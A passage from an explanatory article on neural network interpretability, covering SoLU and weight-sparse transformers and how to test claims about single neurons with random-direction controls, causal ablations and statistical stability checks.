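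In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. But the researchers had to add a normalisation step after SoLU to keep performance from falling. This step can amplify weak activity again, and they found evidence that it let some features that weren't aligned with neurons survive. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to see by making others harder to see.

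Gao, Rajaram and colleagues took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This also privileges the residual coordinates. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

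if we rotate the axes on one side by 45 degrees. The two zeros are gone. A permutation keeps the number of zeros the same, but most rotations don't, so a sparse model can't rotate its residual stream freely.

The resulting circuits can be very simple. One determines whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. An MLP neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies this information from the opening mark to the end of the string. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* contrasts such circuits, which need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, with a 2022 circuit that included over two dozen whole attention heads for a behaviour of similar complexity.

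Sparser weights made the models less capable for their size. Gao and colleagues also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and had only preliminary results on explaining existing dense models. Their work shows that training can produce clean units, but the circuits of a small sparse model may differ from those of the large models people use.

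### Testing a claim about a single neuron

A claim that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps the model name state capitals needs more support than a good description of the neuron's activity, because a random direction in the same layer might have an equally good description. As a control, researchers should apply the same procedure to random directions with the same variance as the neuron. If they generated 20 descriptions of the neuron and kept the best, as the method behind Llama's neuron descriptions does, they should do the same for each random direction.

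The claim also needs a causal test. Changing the neuron's activation switched many answers from capitals to states, which is strong evidence that the neuron matters for these questions. To show that the effect is specific, one would have to check other questions and compare the neuron with matched random directions. Ideally, one would also remove the neuron both alone and together with similar neurons, in case they can replace it.

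Next, the explanation should stay the same when the test data change. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how easily it might not. Suppose we choose the best of 1,000 possible concepts for a neuron by testing them on $n$ random inputs. If the score is accuracy, then with 95% probability every estimate is within

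$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 1000/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.023. But for intersection over union, $n$ counts only the inputs on which the neuron is active or the concept is present. If there are 100 of these, the margin grows to 0.23, which is too large to tell most concepts apart.

Accuracy gives more certain estimates but can be misleading for rare concepts. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, and a neuron is active for 90% of those inputs and about 5% of the rest. The neuron's accuracy is 95%, although fewer than 2% of its activations involve the concept. Yan and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the test data and reporting the set of concepts that are plausibly correct. A claim about a learned feature also needs to be checked across autoencoders trained from different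 seeds.

A claim about only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct doesn't require testing a second model. If someone claims that language models in general have a neuron for state capitals, they need to find it in models trained from other seeds and show that the match is better than the best match among equally many rotated directions. The causal test should also work in those models.
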